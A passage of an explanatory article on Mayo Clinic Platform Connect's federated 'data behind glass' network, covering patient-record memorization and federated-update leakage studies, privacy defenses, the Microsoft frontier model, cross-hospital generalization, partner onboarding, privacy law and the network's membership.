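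The team then added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and trained another version. The label had nothing to do with the patient's health, so the model could recover it only by memorizing the patient's record. On the same scale, where 50 is guessing, this version scored 54.9 for training patients and 50.0 for the others. A model that the team deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 100 for those patients.

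These results are reassuring for models trained on many coded records, but less so for other models. The main model had only 49.5 million parameters, and Li and colleagues found that memorization increases with model size. Mayo also approves a separate cohort for each project, and a cohort for a rare condition may be small. A careful developer would stop training before the model memorized those patients' records, but a dishonest one could make it memorize them deliberately and take the information out in its weights. Mayo's code review might catch that, but the white paper mentions no test for memorization before models leave.

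Some data owners have started to control the models trained on their data. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, has begun restricting the export of AI models trained on certain genomic data because of concerns about the models' weights, according to the online guide *Data Access and Governance*.

### Leaks from federated updates, and the defenses

Federated learning has a further weakness, because the server receives updates from each hospital throughout training. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026) simulated six hospitals training a small language model together. A malicious server secretly altered the model before sending it out, then reconstructed 31% to 44% of 32-token passages exactly from the hospitals' updates. A token is a word or part of one, and a report typically contained 5 to 40 passages.

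The experiment tested a worst case, since the hospitals had no defenses. The alteration made the model about 1.4% larger, so a hospital could have detected it by comparing the model with a published reference version. The researchers expect much less leakage from real networks that use such checks and other protections. The experiment doesn't apply to a developer working in Mayo's container, where no hospital sends updates to a server. It would matter if Connect worked as Halamka and colleagues described in 2023, because the partner hospitals would have to trust whoever ran the server.

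One defense is secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to hide each hospital's update and reveal only the combined result. In the example above, the server would receive the shared value of 0.44 but not the smallest hospital's 0.2. This requires more computing and coordination but has little or no effect on accuracy, because the server still gets the correct average. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent the finished model from memorizing patient data.

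Differential privacy reduces both risks. It limits how much any one patient can affect the model and adds random noise to hide the remaining influence. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially with few patients. Noise large enough to hide the influence of ten patients equals 1% of the total influence in a group of 1,000, but 0.01% in a group of 100,000. Patients with rare diseases are therefore the hardest to protect without making the model less useful to them.

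Parampottupadam and colleagues recommend both defenses but didn't test them, so their study doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using them. The white paper doesn't mention either defense.

### The Microsoft model

The model that Mayo Clinic is developing with Microsoft will test these rules on a much more ambitious project. In its June 2, 2026 announcement, Mayo called it a "frontier" model, meaning one at the leading edge of AI, intended to support a wide range of medical reasoning. Mayo owns the model and will use it first in its own clinics, and Microsoft plans to offer it through its Azure Foundry service.

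Other organizations will use the model through an API, which lets their software send it questions and receive answers. They don't need a copy of the weights for that, so anyone trying to extract patient details would have only the model's answers to work with. Microsoft, however, would normally need to hold the weights on its own computers to run the service.

In the announcement, Mayo's chief executive, Gianrico Farrugia, links the project to the data foundation that Mayo Clinic Platform built. But neither the announcement nor Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft, Mayo Clinic plan to build frontier AI model for healthcare* (2026) mentions data behind glass or says whether its rules apply to the training. If the training runs on Microsoft's computers, Mayo will need either a container that it controls on those computers or an exception to its rule that records never leave.

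It's unclear from the memorization studies how risky such a model would be. Training on data from millions of patients should make it harder for the model to memorize any one of them, but a frontier model would be far larger than the one Stibbe and colleagues tested, and it might also be trained on doctors' notes. As the owner, Mayo could have the model tested for memorization before Microsoft offers it to anyone else. The announcement promises continuous testing in Mayo's clinics but doesn't mention testing for memorization.

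## The partner hospitals and the case for more varied data

If records never leave a hospital, a developer working with one hospital sees only that hospital's patients. Halamka wants a network of hospitals mainly for safety, because a model trained in one place may fail in another. In 2021 he asked whether an ECG algorithm built from "1 million Scandinavian Lutherans" would work in Spain, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *AI Success in Healthcare Requires Transparency, Public-Private Partnership*. Mayo has a similar problem because most of its patients come from the Midwest, Arizona and Florida.

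### Depth, breadth and spread

In This Week Health's *Keynote* (2023), Halamka said training data need three qualities. Depth is the range of information about each patient, such as test results, doctors' notes, scans, genomes and tissue slides. Breadth is the number of patients. Spread is how much the patients differ, which Halamka tested by asking, "How many American Samoans do I have?" He thought Mayo's data on 10 million patients had great depth and some breadth, but that Mayo needed other hospitals for spread.

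A hospital can add breadth without adding spread if the new patients resemble the old ones. Spread is also the hardest of the three to check from outside. Mayo's announcements give the number of patients, images and laboratory results, but describe the variety of the patients only in general terms.

Mayo has seen models fail when they moved between settings. In *Shift Happens*, Halamka and Cerrato describe a palliative care model trained on data from the Rochester community. It worked poorly in Mayo's health system because patients in a specialist hospital and a community hospital differ in how sick they are. In another case, a vendor ran its stroke detection software on CT scans from 10 patients known to have had strokes, and the software detected one. Mayo had cut its radiation dose to 25% of the industry standard, which made the images noisier than those used to train the software.

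Neither failure had anything to do with nationality. The vendor's software would probably still have missed the strokes in Mayo's patients even if it had been trained on patients from 20 countries, all scanned at the standard dose. Training data therefore has to vary in equipment and medical practice as well as in patients, and no training set will cover every hospital's practices.

### Why each hospital has to test a model

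Even a model that is equally accurate everywhere can be useful in one hospital and a nuisance in another. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.80, so it flags 80% of the patients who have a disease, and a specificity of 0.90, so it flags only 10% of those who don't. Two hypothetical hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
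| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |

If p is the proportion of patients with the disease, the share of correct alerts is

(sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

Doctors at Hospital B would see about six false alerts for every correct one, and might start to ignore them all. More varied training data wouldn't help, because the model is no less accurate there. The hospital has to measure the problem on its own patients. It could then decide not to use the model, or have it flag only the most likely cases and accept that it would miss more patients.

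The same arithmetic applies to real tests. *Multisite External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* reports a test of software that detects a weakly pumping heart from an ECG. Of the 13,960 patients tested, 7.9% had the condition. The software's sensitivity was 84.5% and its specificity 83.6%, and 30.5% of its alerts were correct. In a clinic where 2% of patients had the condition, fewer than 10% of alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

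Nigam Shah, the Stanford critic of de-identification, doubts that models always need to work in more than one hospital. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable*, he argues that a model must work for every racial and ethnic group and keep working over time, but that working at other hospitals is a separate requirement. On this view, a large hospital could train a model on its own patients.

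Halamka told This Week Health that hospitals could test outside algorithms on their own data and "locally tune them to your population". But tuning takes data and staff, and Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) say in *Foundation models for electronic health records* that shortages of both make it hard to adapt large health-record models to local hospitals. Hospitals short of data and staff are therefore the least able to adjust a model trained elsewhere, even though they need one most.

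### How a hospital joins Connect

Mayo Clinic Platform's white paper describes what a hospital must do to join.

1. Mayo assesses the hospital's data for quality, completeness and "unique value".
2. The hospital puts its records into a data standard that the whole network uses.
3. It sets up its existing computer systems as a node, a database that it administers itself.
4. Experts certify the records in the node as de-identified under the laws that apply there.

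The common standard matters because a model may treat two words for the same thing as different facts. In Halamka and Cerrato's example, a sepsis model no longer recognizes a symptom after a records system changes "fever" to "pyrexia" in a menu. The white paper doesn't name the network's standard. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic Platform’s Federated Data Network Using OMOP Oncology Model* (2026), Mayo's Orchestrate program now uses the oncology version of OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) for cancer data. This format has standard entries for tumor characteristics, stage, treatment and outcome.

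Once the node is running, the partner controls its data and security and monitors the node continuously. Mayo governs the network as a whole, including customers' access and exports. The white paper says that people may use a partner's data only "as authorized", but it doesn't say whether a partner can refuse a company or project that Mayo has approved. For a hospital whose patients object to a certain company, the right to refuse would be the most important one.

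Partners may have a financial reason to join. When Halamka invited several New York hospitals to test outside algorithms on their own data, he told them "there could be a revenue model" in it.

### Privacy law outside the United States

Mayo applies HIPAA's de-identification rules by default and says it will follow each partner's local requirements. The white paper mentions the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Brazil's equivalent, the LGPD. Both laws exempt anonymous data, but a HIPAA certificate isn't proof of anonymity for either one. The LGPD doesn't count data as anonymized if someone could reverse the process with reasonable effort. Under the GDPR, coded records are personal data for a hospital that can trace them back to its patients.

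A hospital could undo two of the techniques in the white paper, hashing (turning an identifier into a fixed code) and date shifting, if it keeps the key to the codes or the date shifts.

If the records still count as personal data, keeping them in the country may not be enough. European regulators treat it as a transfer when someone abroad views personal data, even if the file never moves. Mayo's customers can view partner hospitals' de-identified records, so the legal case for data behind glass depends on how well each hospital has de-identified them. Mayo lists no partners in the EU, so for now the more pressing of the two laws is the LGPD, which covers the Brazilian partner.

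### From agreements to usable data

Hospitals have joined Connect much faster than their data have become available.

| Hospital | Joined or signed | Data opened to others |
|---|---|---|
| Mercy, United States | July 2022 | To Mayo in May 2024, to outside developers in February 2026 |
| Einstein Hospital Israelita, Brazil | May 2023 | July 2026 |
| Sheba Medical Center, Israel | May 2023 | Not announced |
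| University Health Network, Canada | May 2023 | Not announced |
| Seoul National University Hospital, South Korea | April 2024 | Not announced |
| SingHealth, Singapore | April 2024 | Not announced |
| UC Davis Health, United States | April 2024 | Not announced |
| Aga Khan University, Kenya | By July 2026 | Not announced |

Mercy (2022) announced its ten-year agreement with Mayo on July 26 of that year. Einstein, Sheba and University Health Network joined on May 4, 2023, according to UHN's *Global collaboration with Mayo Clinic*. UC Davis Health (2024) reports that Mayo named eight founding members, including itself, on April 16, 2024.

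The first exchange of data came a month later. News Talk KZRG's *Mayo Clinic and Mercy reach first major milestone in data collaboration* (2024) reported on May 16 that Mayo and Mercy could each analyze the other's de-identified records. Mercy (2026) did not announce access for outside researchers and developers until February 23, 2026. The two systems together then offered data from more than 15.2 million patients, including 12.6 billion images and 1.65 billion clinical notes, according to Mayo Clinic.

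Mercy's data became available to outside developers more than three and a half years after the agreement. Mercy and Mayo should have been one of the easier pairings, since both are American and use records software from Epic, as Catholic Health Association's *Mercy expects data partnership with Mayo Clinic to advance proactive care* notes. Einstein's data took just over three years and became available on July 30, 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *Mayo Clinic and Einstein Hospital Israelita Partner to Expand Mayo Clinic Platform_Connect*). Einstein's president, Sidney Klajner, called this the end of "a technological adaptation stage" that prepares the way for building and testing algorithms.

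In January 2023, Halamka expected the network to cover 100 million patients by the end of that year. Kula reported 40 million patient records in Mayo's magazine in February 2024. A partner page that Mayo Clinic Platform published in 2025 lists seven hospitals whose patient numbers add up to 30.7 million. The data that Mayo has announced as open to developers covers about 18 million patients, with 15.2 million at Mayo and Mercy and 2.9 million listed for Einstein.

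### Who belongs to Connect now

Mayo's published lists of Connect members are inconsistent. In July 2026, Mayo Clinic said that Connect had eight members in seven countries on three continents, but it named only seven members in six countries: Mayo, Mercy, Einstein, Sheba, University Health Network, Seoul National University Hospital and Aga Khan University. Aga Khan University confirms in *Mayo Clinic Platform Connect* that it belongs to the network and says it contributes an East African perspective.

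SingHealth may be the missing eighth member, because adding Singapore would bring the count to seven countries. Alternatively, Mayo Clinic may have reused an old sentence, since it gave the same three numbers in May 2024 for a different set of eight members from only six countries. UC Davis was one of those eight, but the 2025 partner page and the July 2026 announcement omit it without explanation.

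"Three continents" is out of date. The members Mayo named in July 2026 are in North America, South America, Asia and Africa. Microsoft's *Reimagining healthcare delivery and public health with AI* also describes the platform's data as spanning four continents.

In *One Data Network to Rule Them All*, Halamka and Cerrato (2023) wrote that Connect's reach sets it apart from other distributed networks. That is hard to accept given TriNetX, another network that lets researchers query de-identified records from many hospitals. *SGLT2 inhibitors, GLP-1 RAs, and DPP4 inhibitors and the risk of hypomagnesemia*, a study of diabetes drugs, reported that by September 2024 TriNetX held records of more than 153.5 million patients from over 128 organizations in 21 countries. *Long-term risk of incident thyroid cancer after COVID-19* later counted 179 organizations.

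Connect's better claim is the depth of its data. Those two studies describe TriNetX's data as diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results, whereas Mayo and Mercy also offer scans, pathology reports and doctors' notes. A developer training a model to read CT scans needs that depth, but one comparing the side effects of two common drugs in many countries would probably do better with TriNetX.

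### Whether data from more hospitals make better models

No published study seems to have trained or tested a model across Connect's hospitals. Yu and colleagues report no results from partner hospitals for their four projects. *Accelerating AI innovation in healthcare* (2026) also presents four research projects and describes the platform's data as "multi-institutional", but its abstract reports no comparison between institutions.

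Mayo has published a test of a model on another hospital's patients, but the data didn't come through Connect. *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* describes the model, which was built with records from all 19 Mayo hospitals. The researchers tested it on MIMIC-IV, a public set of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess, Halamka's former hospital. Approved researchers can download those records, so the test relied on the kind of copying that data behind glass is meant to replace. Patient data in the ECG study were also sent to a coordinating center.

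The best evidence that varied training data helps comes from outside Mayo. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes a model trained on the records of more than 5 million patients in Taiwan and the United States, after researchers matched the two countries' medical codes. When data were scarce, adding matched records from the other health system helped more than repeating records from the same one. On a public benchmark, the model also beat earlier models trained on data from the same site as the test patients.

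This result partly supports Halamka. Repeated records contain nothing new, so almost any fresh data might have beaten them. To test whether variety itself helps, researchers would have to compare adding a million patients from a second country with adding a million more from the first. The result is stronger evidence for the common data standard, because the researchers attribute much of the benefit to matching the codes.

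Most models are never tested this way. *FoMoH* (2025), which sets out 14 prediction tasks for comparing health-record models, notes that earlier evaluations often used a single institution. *Electronic-Medical-Record-Driven Machine Learning Predictive Model for Hospital-Acquired Pressure Injuries* found that all 15 earlier studies of models for predicting bedsores had tested the models within the hospital system where they were trained. It presents its own test at four other hospitals as an improvement, but all the hospitals in the study belong to a single New York system, Mount Sinai.

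*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* used a design that Connect could copy. The researchers followed patients at four US health systems from the time each system began using the software. One was a safety-net hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured patients.

### Patients the network doesn't reach

Connect's members are mostly large, prestigious city hospitals. In 2024, the network included four of the world's top 11 hospitals, according to AsMA's *Mayo Clinic Expands Its Data Network* (2024). These hospitals attract unusually sick patients, so a model trained in several of them could fail in an ordinary clinic for the same reason as Mayo's palliative care model. Mercy is a useful exception, with 55 hospitals in cities and rural areas. Einstein also runs 30 units in Brazil's public health system, although Mayo doesn't say in its announcements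 whether Einstein's node includes their records.

Halamka, Shah and colleagues, in *The Algorithmically Underserved Need Our Attention*, identify three groups that AI serves badly. The first has no electronic records, because they see no doctor, their clinic uses paper, or they are immigrants who fear the authorities. The second, which includes some Native American and Pacific Island communities, has electronic records but too few people to train a good model. The third has a model that would work for them, but hospitals have withheld it because it works less well for other people.

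A network helps the second group most, since several hospitals together may have enough patients when no single one does. It can't help people who have no electronic records, and it doesn't settle what to do about the third group. Halamka, Shah and colleagues would release a model with warnings about the patients for whom it is likely to be wrong. That is reasonable if doctors heed the warnings, but it still leaves some patients with a worse tool.

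Language is another obstacle. In 2023, Mayo Clinic said Connect would transcend language barriers. A common format can give a diagnosis the same code in São Paulo and St. Louis, but most of the detail in a doctor's note has no code. The published tests of nference's de-identification software used notes from Mayo and Duke, two American health systems. Einstein would need comparable evidence for Portuguese notes before it could rely on such software to protect its patients' privacy.

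A common format also doesn't correct a misleading pattern in the data. Halamka and Cerrato describe a model that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The deaths were recorded correctly, but doctors had treated the asthma patients sooner and more intensively. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent those patients home. If doctors in every partner country also treat asthma patients sooner, adding those countries' records would only reinforce the model's error.
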